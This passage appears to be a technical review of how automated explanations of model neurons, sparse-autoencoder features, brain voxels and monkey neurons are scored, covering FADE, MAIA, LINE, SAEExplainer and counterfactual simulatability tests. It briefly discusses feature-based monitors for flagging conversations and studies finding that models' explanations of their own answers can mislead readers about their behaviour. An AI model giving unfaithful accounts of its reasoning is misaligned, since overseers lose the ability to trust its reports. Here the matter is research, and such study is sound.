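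As noted earlier, a meaningless description passes about half the time for a dense neuron but rarely for a sparse feature, because a tie at 0 is a fail. If any sentence has a probability p of activating the feature, whatever the description, a meaningless description passes with probability

[1 − (1 − p)¹⁰] / 2

If p is 1% and every description either works perfectly or is meaningless, the neurons' 86% implies that 71% of their descriptions work, while the features' 56% implies that about 54% of theirs do. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 17. The exact numbers depend on p, which differs between features.

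A pass rate of 6%, among the lowest in the table, is about what meaningless descriptions would get for features active on 1.3% of sentences. Descriptions of the effects of GPT-2's MLP features may therefore contain no usable information about their triggers.

### Four measures and what they diagnose

FADE, a framework by Puri and colleagues, replaces the single pass-or-fail result with four scores, each of which detects a different kind of error in a description.

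Clarity is the generation test described earlier, with natural text as the comparison. Responsiveness uses natural text for both the related and unrelated examples. A judge rates whether each excerpt expresses the concept clearly, partly or not at all, and the researchers discard those that partly express it. Responsiveness, like clarity, is scored with the absolute Gini coefficient. Purity is the average precision on the excerpts used for responsiveness, so it falls if unrelated text also activates the feature strongly.

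Faithfulness is a steering test. The model continues 50 excerpts for 30 tokens at each of seven settings, which multiply the activation by −50, −10, −1, 0, 1, 10 or 50. The judge counts how many continuations express the concept. The score is

faithfulness = max(R_best − R₀, 0) / (1 − R₀)

where R_best is the highest share of continuations that express the concept at any setting, and R₀ is the share when the feature is set to zero. If the concept appears in 2% of continuations with the feature off and in 20% at the best setting, faithfulness is 0.18 / 0.98, or about 0.18.

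The first three scores work best in combination.

| Pattern | Likely problem | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Low clarity, high responsiveness and purity | The description is close but too imprecise to write from | "belt" for a feature that responds to "under someone's belt" |
| Low clarity and purity | The feature responds to the named concept but also to much unrelated text | a feature that responds to "each" and many other common words |
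| High clarity and responsiveness, low purity | The description captures one of several meanings | names such as "Bryson" for a neuron that also responds to some uses of "is" and to code |
| Low responsiveness and purity | The description is too broad | a general theme for a feature with a narrow trigger |

Boggust and colleagues point out that an overly broad description should also lower clarity. The patterns are only clues, since the helper model can also cause low clarity.

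The "Bryson" neuron shows why one score is not enough. Its description, from the research organisation Transluce, had a simulation score of 0.77 and good clarity and responsiveness, but almost no purity. A rival description that mentioned only the word "is" had higher purity but lower clarity and responsiveness. Neither description covers everything the neuron responds to.

### Neurons and autoencoder features in FADE

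Puri and colleagues evaluated about 1,000 randomly chosen components for each comparison. The next table covers layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. They based their own descriptions on text that strongly activates each component, and the other descriptions come from Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues features.

| Components | Descriptions | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
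| Neurons | own | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| SAE, 16,000 features | own | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| SAE, 65,000 features | own | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| SAE, 16,000 features | Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| SAE, 65,000 features | Neuronpedia | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.13 |

SAE features have higher purity than neurons but lower clarity. The higher purity is expected if each feature responds to fewer things. Puri and colleagues found a cluster of features with low clarity and decent scores on natural text, the same pattern as "belt". They argue that SAE features respond to such specific patterns that text generated from a slightly imprecise description fails to activate them, and that larger SAEs divide concepts even more finely. Some of the difference in clarity may instead come from dense neurons that respond to the style of generated text.

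Better descriptions of triggers barely changed faithfulness. When the explainer saw 20 worked examples instead of none, clarity for SAE features rose from 0.53 to 0.61, while faithfulness went from 0.17 to 0.16. Describing a feature by the ten words it promotes most raised faithfulness to 0.29, compared with 0.21 for the researchers' own descriptions, but lowered clarity from 0.57 to 0.38. For example, one feature responds most strongly to the phrase "into trouble" and promotes words about trouble. A description that mentioned the phrase scored higher on clarity, while a list of words such as "troubles" and "difficulties" scored higher on faithfulness.

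These differences need some caution, because what seem to be the same descriptions of the 16,000-feature SAE have an average faithfulness of 0.17 in one comparison and 0.21 in another. Using the best of seven settings also makes noise look like success. Suppose steering has no effect on a concept that appears in 2% of continuations. With 50 continuations per setting, the average score would still be about 0.03, and for a concept that appears in 0.5% of them it would be about 0.015. The averages for neurons in four layers of Gemma ranged from 0.009 to 0.025, so they are hard to distinguish from no effect.

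The comparison between neurons and SAE features is also unfair, because the steering settings multiply a neuron's existing activation but an SAE feature's highest activation in the corpus, so features are usually steered much more strongly. The researchers also did not check whether the steered text was still grammatical, and they acknowledge that faithfulness does not suit neurons that suppress a concept.

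FADE is also limited because it skips the steering test when clarity or responsiveness is below 0.5. For example, "war" correctly describes the effect of the business feature, but it could fail on clarity and never reach the steering test. FADE is therefore good at checking whether a description of triggers also predicts the effect, but it can miss features whose triggers and effects differ.

### Effects in the right context

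Steering from a prompt such as "I think" can force a feature on outside its usual contexts. The business feature normally activates in sentences about competition, and forcing it on elsewhere may produce text about battles instead of trade wars. *From Input to Output* (2026) therefore changes a feature in contexts where it is already active and bases its output score on the resulting changes in token scores. It treats vocabulary projection as a more accurate guide to these effects in later layers than in middle ones.

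*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) also looks at features in context, using transcoders. These resemble SAEs but approximate what an MLP layer computes instead of reconstructing its activations. One feature in layer 21 of Gemma 2 2B activates on the word "on" and certain verbs. Its main effect is to help the model produce phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on". A generation test of the explanation "the word *on*" could succeed without revealing this effect.

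To find such effects, they let the model continue a text that activates the feature and estimate how much the feature contributed to each new token:

contribution = a · (d · J · u)

Here a is the feature's activation, d is the direction it writes to the residual stream, J describes how later layers pass that direction on, and u is the token's output direction. The calculation is approximate because it treats attention patterns and other non-linear steps as fixed. Features in early layers rarely contributed directly to the output. Features in later layers mostly influenced the first new token, though some helped to produce whole phrases.

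One method derives feature descriptions from the model's weights, without a corpus or an explainer model. For each feature, it finds tokens with unusually strong connections to the feature, either directly or through features in earlier layers, and keeps only those that activate the feature on their own. The description can also include the tokens that the feature promotes. The method produced descriptions for 59% of features in GPT-2, 33% in Gemma 2 2B and 25% in Llama 3.2 1B. The remaining features had no trigger that worked without context.

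Golimblevskaia and colleagues evaluated these descriptions with FADE, using about 250 features per layer. The descriptions generally scored higher on clarity and responsiveness than those based on activating text, but lower on purity, probably because the features also respond to patterns that no single token captures. Faithfulness was low for every method, including the baselines, and rose somewhat in later layers.

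The low faithfulness may come from the small effect of single features rather than from poor descriptions. A transcoder feature adds only a small part of one layer's output to the residual stream, and other features can compensate for a change in it. Golimblevskaia and colleagues suggest steering groups of features or whole circuits instead. The difficulty of changing GPT-2 XL's answers through single neurons also suggests that a single component may have little effect on its own. A low steering score can mean that the description is wrong about the effect, that the effect is too small to see, or that the component acts only together with others. Comparing descriptions of the same feature helps, because the size of the effect is the same for all of them.

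### When a description of triggers is enough

*Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey, ranks output-based tests as the most rigorous because they check whether a description reflects a feature's actual function. That ranking makes sense for descriptions of a feature's function. But "this feature is active on text about business competition" describes only what triggers the feature, so a failed steering test does not refute it.

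For some purposes, a claim about triggers is enough. If a company wants to flag conversations about making weapons, it can use a feature that is reliably active on them. The alarm works whether the feature promotes words about weapons, promotes a refusal or does nothing. This conclusion comes from reasoning about what a monitor does, rather than from an experiment. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* offers some support for the distinction, since it links the need for intervention tests to controlling and editing models. *SAEExplainer* reports scores for both triggers and effects, so readers can use whichever suits their purpose.

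To justify the alarm, the company would need to know not just the result of a generation test, but also how many real conversations about weapons the feature misses and how many harmless ones activate it. If it wanted to predict what the model was about to write, rather than recognise what the user had asked, it would also need to know the feature's effect on the output. An alarm built on the business feature could detect business talk well, but an operator who had seen only the feature's triggers would not expect the language of war in the model's output.

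## Using the score to search for better explanations

A researcher can use the score to find explanations as well as grade them, by keeping the best-scoring of several candidates, revising a candidate after seeing its score, or training a model to write explanations that score well. The more extensive the search, the more the result depends on any faults in the score.

### Keeping the best of several candidates

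Picking a winner introduces a bias even when the test itself is fair. Suppose five candidate explanations are equally good, and the researcher tests each on ten related and ten unrelated inputs. If responses vary as much within each set as they do over the corpus, each score has a standard error of 0.45 in corpus units. Some candidates get lucky inputs, and the researcher keeps the luckiest. The highest of five draws from a bell curve is on average 1.16 standard errors above the mean, so the winner looks better than it is by about

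1.16 × 0.45 = 0.52

Selecting the highest-scoring explanation biases its score upward by 0.25 with two candidates and by about 0.84 with twenty. If the spread of responses was similar in SASC's comparison with human explanations of BERT, selection alone could account for most of the 0.6 difference in average scores.

Choosing the highest-scoring explanation is still worthwhile when the candidates differ in true quality. If their true quality also has a standard deviation of 0.45, the chosen explanation is on average 0.37 better than a typical candidate. Its score is on average 0.74 higher, so half of the apparent gain is luck.

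The remedy is to write new inputs for the winner and report only the new score. This takes 20 inputs on top of the 100 already used for the five candidates. The new score is just as noisy, but it is as likely to be too low as too high. Averaging it with the old score, or repeating the test until the result looks good, brings the bias back. New inputs can't correct a fault that affects every batch, such as a component that responds to the helper model's tidy prose.

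### An agent that designs its own experiments

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes MAIA, a system that uses a language model, GPT-4V, to design tests of a neuron in an image model. GPT-4V writes short programs that can fetch the 15 ImageNet pictures with the strongest responses, generate a picture from a description, or edit an existing picture. For example, it can add a bow tie to a pet and to a child to test whether the neuron responds only when both the tie and the animal are present. After each experiment, GPT-4V revises its hypothesis based on the neuron's responses, without a formula to maximise.

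The researchers evaluated MAIA on 100 neurons in each of three image models. They compared its descriptions with those from MILAN, which only captions the images that activate a neuron most. For a quarter of the neurons, they also compared them with descriptions by human experts who had MAIA's tools. For each description, a new copy of GPT-4 wrote seven prompts for pictures that should activate the neuron and seven for neutral pictures. For "intricate masks", the prompts included "A Venetian mask" and the neutral "A red bus". Three descriptions gave 42 prompts per neuron. Another copy of GPT-4 then chose the seven prompts that fitted each description best and the seven that fitted it least, and the researchers measured the neuron's responses to pictures generated from them.

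MAIA's descriptions predicted the responses better than MILAN's in all three models and often did as well as the experts' descriptions. The results were similar for artificial neurons with known triggers, such as "stripes", "trains or instruments" and "a dog, but only with a leash".

Because the prompts are pooled, one description can be tested on pictures inspired by another, but the matching step removes most of this benefit. Suppose one description of the pets neuron is "dogs" and another is "pets". The pictures of cats fit "dogs" neither best nor worst, so they are likely to be among the 28 prompts that don't count towards its score. The evaluation therefore rarely penalises a description for being too narrow. Like MAIA's own experiments, it also relies on responses to generated pictures, although the pictures are new.

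An independent check was less favourable. In the crowdsourced study described earlier, Oikarinen and colleagues measured how well explanations matched a neuron's responses to all images. Averaged over both models and both ways of combining the labels, the correlation was 0.12 for MAIA, 0.16 for CLIP-Dissect, which runs no experiments, and 0.19 for Linear Explanations. The researchers ran MAIA with GPT-4o in place of GPT-4V, so an outdated model is unlikely to explain the result. They suggest that methods built on language models focus on the strongest responses, which makes their explanations too specific, and that the quality of their explanations varies more. These problems also affect methods that never test a hypothesis, so the study doesn't show that MAIA's experiments made its explanations too specific.

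Rott Shaham and colleagues warn that MAIA needs human guidance to avoid confirmation bias and drawing conclusions from small samples. As a partial safeguard, MAIA can have a copy of GPT-4V describe the pictures without access to the earlier experiments. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) extends MAIA's approach with SAIA, an agent whose code can reuse results from earlier experiments.

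Small samples are still common. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a MAIA agent to label visual concepts. Its instructions are to prefer experiments with one to three prompts or edits and to stop when confident. This stopping rule can produce the same bias as picking the best of several candidates, because a few lucky responses may end the search.

### Searching on the average response

*LINE* replaces this open-ended investigation with a fixed loop. It starts with ten ImageNet class names, five that score well on photographs and five chosen at random. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, receives the names and their scores and proposes a new concept. An image generator then draws five pictures of the concept, and the concept's score is the neuron's average response to these pictures. After ten rounds, the language model proposes a summary of the three best concepts, and the method returns the highest-scoring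 concept.

For one neuron, the starting names included "pool table" with a score of 0.88 and "dumbbell" with 0.72. In the third round, the language model proposed "weightlifting", which scored 1.46, the highest in the search. The seven remaining rounds produced ideas such as "iron" and "heavy bar", and repeated "dumbbell" and "barbell". The repeated concepts got the same scores as before because *LINE* uses fixed random seeds for each concept, so proposing a concept again adds no new evidence.

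The main reported measures are the AUC and normalised mean difference from *CoSy*. The normalised mean difference is almost the same as the average response, the score that guides the search. Because the control pictures are fixed for a given neuron, the two measures always rank candidate explanations in the same order on the same concept pictures. *CoSy* generates new pictures for the final test, but *LINE* and its *CoSy* evaluation both use SDXL to generate them.

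The researchers recognised this problem and added two checks. One replaced SDXL with another generator, FLUX, during the search. The other used real images instead of generated ones, and measured the correlation between a neuron's responses and SigLIP's estimate of how well each image fits the label. The table shows averages over six models with 100 neurons each.

| Labels | AUC | Normalised mean difference | Correlation with SigLIP |
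|---|---|---|---|
| *LINE* | 0.95 | 3.71 | 0.047 |
| *LINE*, searching with FLUX | 0.93 | 3.41 | 0.046 |
| *LINE*, best starting name only | 0.90 | 3.01 | 0.045 |
| *LINE*, three best concepts joined | 0.96 | 3.86 | 0.072 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 2.74 | 0.024 |
| INVERT | 0.82 | 1.81 | 0.024 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.76 | 2.06 | 0.041 |

Searching with FLUX reduces the lead over CLIP-Dissect in the mean difference from 0.97 to 0.67, so perhaps a third of the lead depends on using the same generator for the search and the test.

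Compared with the best starting name, the loop raises the mean difference by 0.70, or almost a quarter, but it raises the correlation by only 0.002, which is within the margin of error. In three of the six models, the starting name has the higher correlation. The search clearly improves the measure it optimises, but there is little sign that its labels describe the neurons' overall behaviour any better. For this reason, *LINE* suggests choosing a different score for future searches.

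*LINE*'s lead over other methods also needs qualification. A software bug affected Describe-and-Dissect's results on the two vision transformers. On the other four models, Describe-and-Dissect has an average correlation of 0.058, compared with 0.056 for *LINE*. The *LINE* researchers also removed class names that *CoSy* had added to the vocabularies for CLIP-Dissect and INVERT, and both methods scored lower than in *CoSy*'s tests. If *LINE* is compared with the better of those two methods' scores in *CoSy*, its lead in AUC on the four models in both studies is between 0 and 0.05, instead of between 0.05 and 0.15. This comparison is approximate because the two studies sampled different neurons.

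### Training an explainer on the score

Both of these systems start a new search for every neuron. *SAEExplainer* instead trains a language model to write explanations of SAE features. The researchers insert the feature's direction into the model's own activations at a placeholder word in the prompt, and the model writes an explanation without seeing any example texts.

The model first learns to imitate existing explanations from Neuronpedia. Then, for each of several thousand other features, it writes six candidate explanations. A helper model writes four related texts for each candidate, but no unrelated ones. The winning explanation is the one whose text produces the feature's strongest response among all 24 texts.

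The winner is then paired with a losing explanation, usually the best candidate that scored at least 15% lower. The researchers train on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which minimises

−log σ(β[log(p_w / q_w) − log(p_l / q_l)])

Here p_w and p_l are the probabilities that the model now gives to the winning and losing explanations, and q_w and q_l are the probabilities it gave them before this round of training. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how far the model may move from its earlier probabilities. The loss falls as the winner becomes more likely relative to the loser. After one round, the improved model writes new candidate explanations for a second round.

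A lucky text may decide which of five candidate explanations wins for one feature, but such errors largely cancel over the thousands of pairs used in this process. The model still picks up consistent faults in the score. For example, if explanations packed with specific terms tend to produce the strongest single response, the model learns to write them.

The evaluation used 300 new features from each of six layers, and different prompts from those used in training. The next table shows scores on two tests from Gur-Arieh and colleagues. The input score measures how well a description captures what triggers a feature, and the output score measures how well it captures the feature's effects. Neuronpedia's default explanations come from GPT-4o mini.

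| Features | Input: default / GPT-5 / *SAEExplainer* | Output: default / GPT-5 / *SAEExplainer* |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 63 / 77 / 77 | 63 / 63 / 71 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 70 / 86 / 84 | 57 / 64 / 72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 49 / 63 / 68 | 69 / 70 / 76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 25 | 56 / 77 / 78 | 69 / 76 / 77 |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 10 | 67 / 73 / 83 | 64 / 62 / 68 |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 22 | 38 / 47 / 51 | 33 / 40 / 38 |

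Each figure has a standard error of about 2 to 3 points, so many of the differences from GPT-5 are within the margin of error. Averaged over the six layers, the lead over GPT-5 is 3 points on the input score and 5 on the output score. The lead is largest, at 8 points, on generative accuracy, which is also the measure closest to the training signal. Generative accuracy is the share of ten new sentences that produce more than half of the feature's highest known response.

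Unlike training, the input score uses unrelated sentences, but they make little difference here. In Llama's layer 15, the average response is 7.19 to the related sentences and 0.01 to the unrelated ones. Training could therefore leave out unrelated sentences with little harm, though this would not hold for a dense neuron.

The output score is more independent because it measures the effect of amplifying a feature, and training never used that information. Its rise is therefore evidence that the explanations improved on more than the measure used in training. But the judge is instructed to look for the explanation's literal words as well as its themes, so a list of keywords could raise this score too.

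### Keyword lists and narrow explanations

*SAEExplainer* gives examples of how training changes the model's explanations. For one feature, the first explanation was "references to naval ships and their specifications", and none of its test sentences passed. After two rounds, the explanation described the building and commissioning of ships, particularly Royal Navy ships, including whether they were cancelled and what became of them, and every test sentence passed. The first version may have been too broad. But the test sentences only cover what the explanation mentions, so they can't show whether the feature also responds to French or American ships.

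In another case, the training seems to have found the right trigger but, as with the Dart feature, may have added detail that doesn't matter. GPT-5 had explained a feature as responding to third-person verbs ending in "-s", but the feature didn't respond to a sentence written from this explanation. The trained model's explanation was film titles that include the word "Hates". The helper model wrote a sentence with three such titles, and the response was 12.44, over four times the highest value listed for real text. Training on the highest response doesn't penalise including the film titles, even if only the word matters.

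In a more direct test, the researchers varied the amount of search by training explainers on one layer of Gemma 2 9B with 2, 6 and 10 candidates per feature. With each increase, generative accuracy rose and the output score fell. They conclude that a larger pool favours explanations that produce very strong responses but have a narrower meaning. Three settings on one layer are limited evidence, but we would expect this pattern if the search exploits a fault in the score.

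The results for *LINE* suggest the same. Joining a neuron's three best concepts raised the correlation with SigLIP from 0.047 to 0.072 but hardly changed the *CoSy* scores. The single labels apparently missed much of what the neurons respond to, and *CoSy* could not detect this. Some of the gain may come from synonyms that help SigLIP to recognise the same concept. The researchers acknowledge that the search can narrow to one concept when a neuron responds to several. In the "weightlifting" example, the label leaves out pool tables, which had the highest score at the start.

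*SAEExplainer* also includes a human check. Three annotators read an explanation and chose which of two texts with similar meanings activated the feature. One text activated it strongly and the other did not activate it at all. On average, the annotators chose correctly for 43.7 of 50 features with the trained model's explanations, 40.7 with Claude's, 37.3 with GPT-5's and 31.0 with Neuronpedia's default ones. Guessing would give 25. The improvement over the default explanations is therefore unlikely to come only from exploiting the generation test, but 50 features are too few to show whether the trained model's explanations are better than Claude's.

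This check can expose an explanation that is too broad, because it would also fit the inactive text. The check is much less likely to expose one that is too narrow, because the active text always comes from the feature's strongest responses. To find narrow explanations, the annotators would need to see texts from the feature's whole range of responses and judge how many the explanation covers.

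## Brain recordings and whole answers as the thing explained

The response in a generation test can be an activation inside a model, blood flow in a patch of a volunteer's brain, or the firing of a neuron in a monkey. Researchers also test explanations of a language model's whole answer to a question, but these explanations need a different kind of test because an answer is not a number.

### Stories written for a brain scanner

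*Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories* (Antonello, Singh and colleagues, 2024) explains what makes small patches of the human brain respond to language. Three volunteers each listened to about 20 hours of stories while functional MRI recorded their brain responses. Functional MRI tracks changes in blood oxygen, which follow neural activity by a few seconds, in small cubes of tissue called voxels, 2.6 millimetres wide in this study. For each voxel, the researchers trained a predictive model that estimates the voxel's response as a weighted sum of a language model's activations on the story text. They then used SASC to explain 1,500 of these predictive models with short phrases such as "food preparation".

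Next, they chose 17 voxels in each volunteer and had GPT-4 write 17-paragraph stories, with one paragraph for each voxel's explanation. They prompted GPT-4 to keep the story coherent and to include phrases that produced strong responses in the predictive model. They generated eight stories for each volunteer and used the best two for the first and third volunteers and the best six for the second. The volunteers read the stories in the scanner at roughly the pace of speech. The second volunteer also listened to five stories as synthetic speech, which worked slightly less well.

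The score for a voxel is the difference between two averages:

score = mean response to its own paragraphs − mean response to all other paragraphs

The other voxels' paragraphs therefore serve as the unrelated inputs. GPT-4 wrote all the paragraphs as part of the same story, so a voxel doesn't score higher just for responding to GPT-4's style. But some paragraphs overlap in subject, so a voxel for "locations" will probably also respond to the paragraph about "directions", which lowers its score even if the explanation is right.

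Of the 51 voxels, 41 responded more strongly to their own paragraphs. The average rise was 0.198 standard deviations of the voxel's activity, and it was statistically significant in each volunteer. Antonello and colleagues estimate that the largest rise their approach could produce is between 0.4 and 0.7 for most voxels. The 51 were favourable cases, though, because the researchers chose them from the voxels whose predictive models seemed most trustworthy.

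Results for single voxels in the first and third volunteers are also imprecise. With two stories, each voxel has only two related paragraphs and 32 unrelated ones, so its score has about three times the variance that six stories would give. The first volunteer also moved more in the scanner, which adds noise.

### Why the brain is a harder test than the predictive model

Running the stories through the predictive model tests only whether an explanation describes that model. If the model is wrong about the voxel, an explanation that describes the model accurately will be wrong too, but still score high. That explanation should fail when the stories are tested in the scanner.

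The second volunteer's results show how much this matters. For six of the 17 voxels, the table gives the rise that the predictive model implied and the rise measured in the scanner.

| Explanation | Predicted rise | Measured rise |
|---|---|---|
| measurements | 3.43 | 0.79 |
| food preparation | 1.61 | 0.60 |
| locations | 1.90 | 0.46 |
| time | 2.25 | 0.16 |
| hair and clothing | 1.30 | −0.10 |
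| surprise | 1.38 | −0.14 |
| Average of all 17 | 1.49 | 0.26 |

The predictive models predicted a rise for all 17 voxels, so a test on the models alone would have supported every explanation. In the brain, three of the 17 responses fell, and the average rise was less than a fifth of the predicted one. One reason is that a paragraph full of measurements is unlike the podcasts the models were trained on, and some predictions became impossibly large. Voxels with a larger predicted rise still tended to have a larger measured one, with a correlation of 0.67 in this volunteer, although the average correlation over all three volunteers was only 0.19.

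A failed test does not show whether the explanation, the story or the predictive model is at fault. Antonello and colleagues checked the stories by having a language model estimate how much of each paragraph fitted its explanation. The paragraphs fitted well, and the degree of fit had almost no relation to success in the scanner. A stability score did predict success. To compute it, the researchers built a second predictive model for each voxel from a different language model and measured how well the two predictive models agreed on which phrases should produce strong responses. The measured rise tended to be larger where they agreed more. The researchers conclude by elimination that most failures come from the predictive models, but noise could also account for some failures because there were only two stories for two of the volunteers.

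The stories also test slightly more than the explanation, because the prompts included phrases chosen for the particular voxel. The researchers therefore checked other voxels with the same explanation. Their responses also rose, but by an average of 0.14 instead of 0.19.

An explanation can pass the test and still be incomplete. One voxel was explained as "birthdays", but Antonello and colleagues think it more plausibly responds to something broader, such as social gatherings. Paragraphs about birthdays would produce a strong response either way. When the researchers tested two explanations of the same voxel, usually only one of them raised its response. They also tried to predict each voxel's response from the answers to a single yes-or-no question about the text. On average, these predictions correlated with the real responses at 0.056, compared with 0.104 for the full predictive model,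 so one short phrase probably leaves out much of what many voxels respond to.

### Telling similar brain regions apart

The same method works for whole regions if the researcher averages over their voxels. Antonello and colleagues tested eight regions they had located with separate scans. In the second volunteer, all eight responded significantly more to their own paragraphs than to the others. Several explanations, such as "body parts" for a region known to respond to bodies, matched what neuroscientists already believed.

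Three of the regions respond to places: the retrosplenial cortex, the parahippocampal place area and the occipital place area. Paragraphs written for any one of them activated all three. The researchers therefore searched for explanations that would raise the predicted response of one region and lower that of the other two. They also told GPT-4 what to leave out. For example, paragraphs about directions could not name any specific location, although the two usually appear together in ordinary text.

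In the second volunteer, "location names" selectively activated the retrosplenial cortex and "unappetizing foods" the parahippocampal place area, but "spatial positioning and directions" still activated all three regions. In the third volunteer, the researchers separated all three. Microsoft Research's *Understanding the brain with AI-driven explanations and experiments*, which announces that *Nature Neuroscience* has accepted the paper, says that the method separated the three regions but does not mention the failure in the second volunteer. An explanation chosen for contrast, such as "unappetizing foods", describes what distinguishes a region from its neighbours, which may be a minor part of what the region responds to.

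The researchers also searched the prefrontal cortex for small regions that nobody had described. They kept candidates with a high stability score and tested them with new stories. In the second volunteer, 47 of 73 candidates responded as predicted, compared with 21 of 128 in the third. Some of the successful candidates were in similar places in both brains, including regions for dialogue, clock times and measurements. These regions are promising but not yet established, because the success rates differ greatly and come from only two people.

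Antonello and colleagues also used the method to argue that five language regions do the same job. They tried to find text that would activate each region without the others, and found none. They take this as strong support for their view, provided that the search would have found a difference if there were one. There is some reason to doubt that it would have, since the search failed to isolate the occipital place area in one volunteer but succeeded in another.

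### Monkey neurons and their digital twins

*Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to neurons in the visual cortex of macaque monkeys, but tests the explanations only on a "digital twin", a network trained to predict how each recorded neuron responds to an image. The study covers 438 neurons in V1, an early visual area, and 205 in V4, a later one. These are the neurons that the twin predicted well enough on images it was not trained on, 84% of those recorded in V1 and 52% in V4.

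For each neuron, the researchers used the twin to find the 15 photographs, out of 1.2 million, that gave the strongest responses and the 15 that gave the weakest. Gemini 3.0 Pro summarised captions of these photographs into one explanation of what activates the neuron and, for neurons with enough background activity, another of what suppresses it. It then wrote 15 prompts for each explanation, and the image generator Imagen 4.0 produced the pictures. A text prompt can't reliably control where a feature appears or at what angle, so the researchers rotated, shifted and rescaled each picture and kept the version with the best predicted response.

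Searching over rotations can make any picture look more effective, so the control applied the same transformations to random photographs. The table shows the share of neurons for which the images reached the extremes of the twin's responses to the 1.2 million photographs.

| Area and explanation | Target percentile | Generated images | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4, activating | above the 95th | 96.1% | 8.8% |
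| V4, activating | above the 99th | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| V4, suppressing | below the 5th | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, activating | above the 95th | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, activating | above the 99th | 80.6% | 0.7% |
| V1, suppressing | below the 5th | 56.6% | 23.5% |

The control may be less strict than it looks. According to the table's caption in the paper, the figures for generated images use each neuron's best image. If the control also used the best of its 15 random photographs, that photograph would be above the 95th percentile for 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%, of neurons, even without transformations. The control figure is about 8%, so the control can't have been scored that way. Another caption refers to median responses, and if both columns use medians, the comparison is fair. Even if they don't, the best of 15 untransformed photographs would pass the 99th percentile for only 14% of neurons, far below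 the 80% or more in the table. The explanations therefore probably carry real information about the twin, but the size of the generated images' advantage over the control is uncertain.

The control also uses photographs instead of generated pictures, so it does not rule out a response to Imagen's style. But a general preference for generated pictures would have raised the response to the suppressing pictures too, since Imagen also generated those. In V4, they instead pushed nearly every tested neuron's predicted response to the bottom of the range. The argument is weaker for V1, where the suppressing pictures often failed to suppress the response. Lad and colleagues suggest that language may be too coarse for the exact angles and spacings that matter to V1 neurons, or that one description can't cover everything that suppresses a neuron.

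Every percentage in the table comes from the twin alone, and so does the choice of the strongest and weakest photographs. No monkey saw the generated images. Lad and colleagues acknowledge this and note that earlier experiments have checked twins of similar design against real neurons. They also warn that the captioning model, the image generator and the V4 twin all learned from images much like the test photographs, so the models' outputs may agree for reasons unrelated to the neuron. In the human results, predictive models implied a rise in three voxels whose responses fell, so a test in monkeys could also contradict the twin. Brain scans are much noisier than recordings of single neurons, so the failure rate in monkeys could be quite different.

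### When a model explains its own answer

The thing explained can also be the behaviour of a whole language model, which usually explains its own answers in words. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a reader can use such an explanation to predict the model's answers to other questions, a property the paper calls counterfactual simulatability. Suppose a model says that eagles can fly because "all birds can fly". A reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it says they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though the second answer is correct.

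The test has four steps:

1. A helper model reads the explanation and writes new questions, ten for each explanation in the main task.
2. People decide whether the explanation implies an answer to each question, using common sense to fill gaps. They discard questions for which it implies none.
3. The researcher puts the remaining questions to the model.
4. Precision is the share of these questions on which the model gives the implied answer.

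A second score, generality, is one minus the average similarity between the remaining questions. "All birds can fly" applies to more varied questions than "eagles can fly".

Unlike a contrastive test, this test uses only questions whose answers the explanation implies. The researcher therefore keeps "Can penguins fly?" and discards "Is Paris in France?", which would be a natural unrelated input in a contrastive test. Each question comes with its own predicted answer, so the score does not need a second set of inputs to show what a normal response looks like.

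On yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning, explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80%. To check that the test could detect bad explanations, Chen and colleagues made a model justify the answer it had not chosen. Precision was 38.2% for these explanations and 83.4% for normal ones. Precision did not correlate with how factually correct and coherent people judged an explanation to be, so human approval is a poor substitute for the test.

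The second step is partly subjective. Human annotators agreed only moderately on these questions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4 agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with one another (0.49).

### Summaries and medical suggestions

For open-ended tasks, a reader can't predict the exact wording of an answer. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore breaks each explanation into small pieces of information. For news summaries, an explanation might be that a summary should include the key event and any quotations. A new article can be used in the test if it contains all of these elements, and precision is the share of them that appear in the model's summary. For medical suggestions, the new question must contain all the patient details in the explanation,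 and precision is the share of the explanation's suggested actions that the model repeats.

People judged explanations that GPT-4 Turbo wrote. GPT-4 Turbo then judged explanations from three models in a larger test. The table shows precision when the model explained itself before or after answering.

| Task | Model explained | Judge | Explanation first | Answer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | GPT-4 Turbo | people | 0.81 | 0.89 |
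| News summaries | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| News summaries | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| News summaries | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Medical suggestions | GPT-4 Turbo | people | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Medical suggestions | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| Medical suggestions | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Medical suggestions | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.56 | 0.66 |

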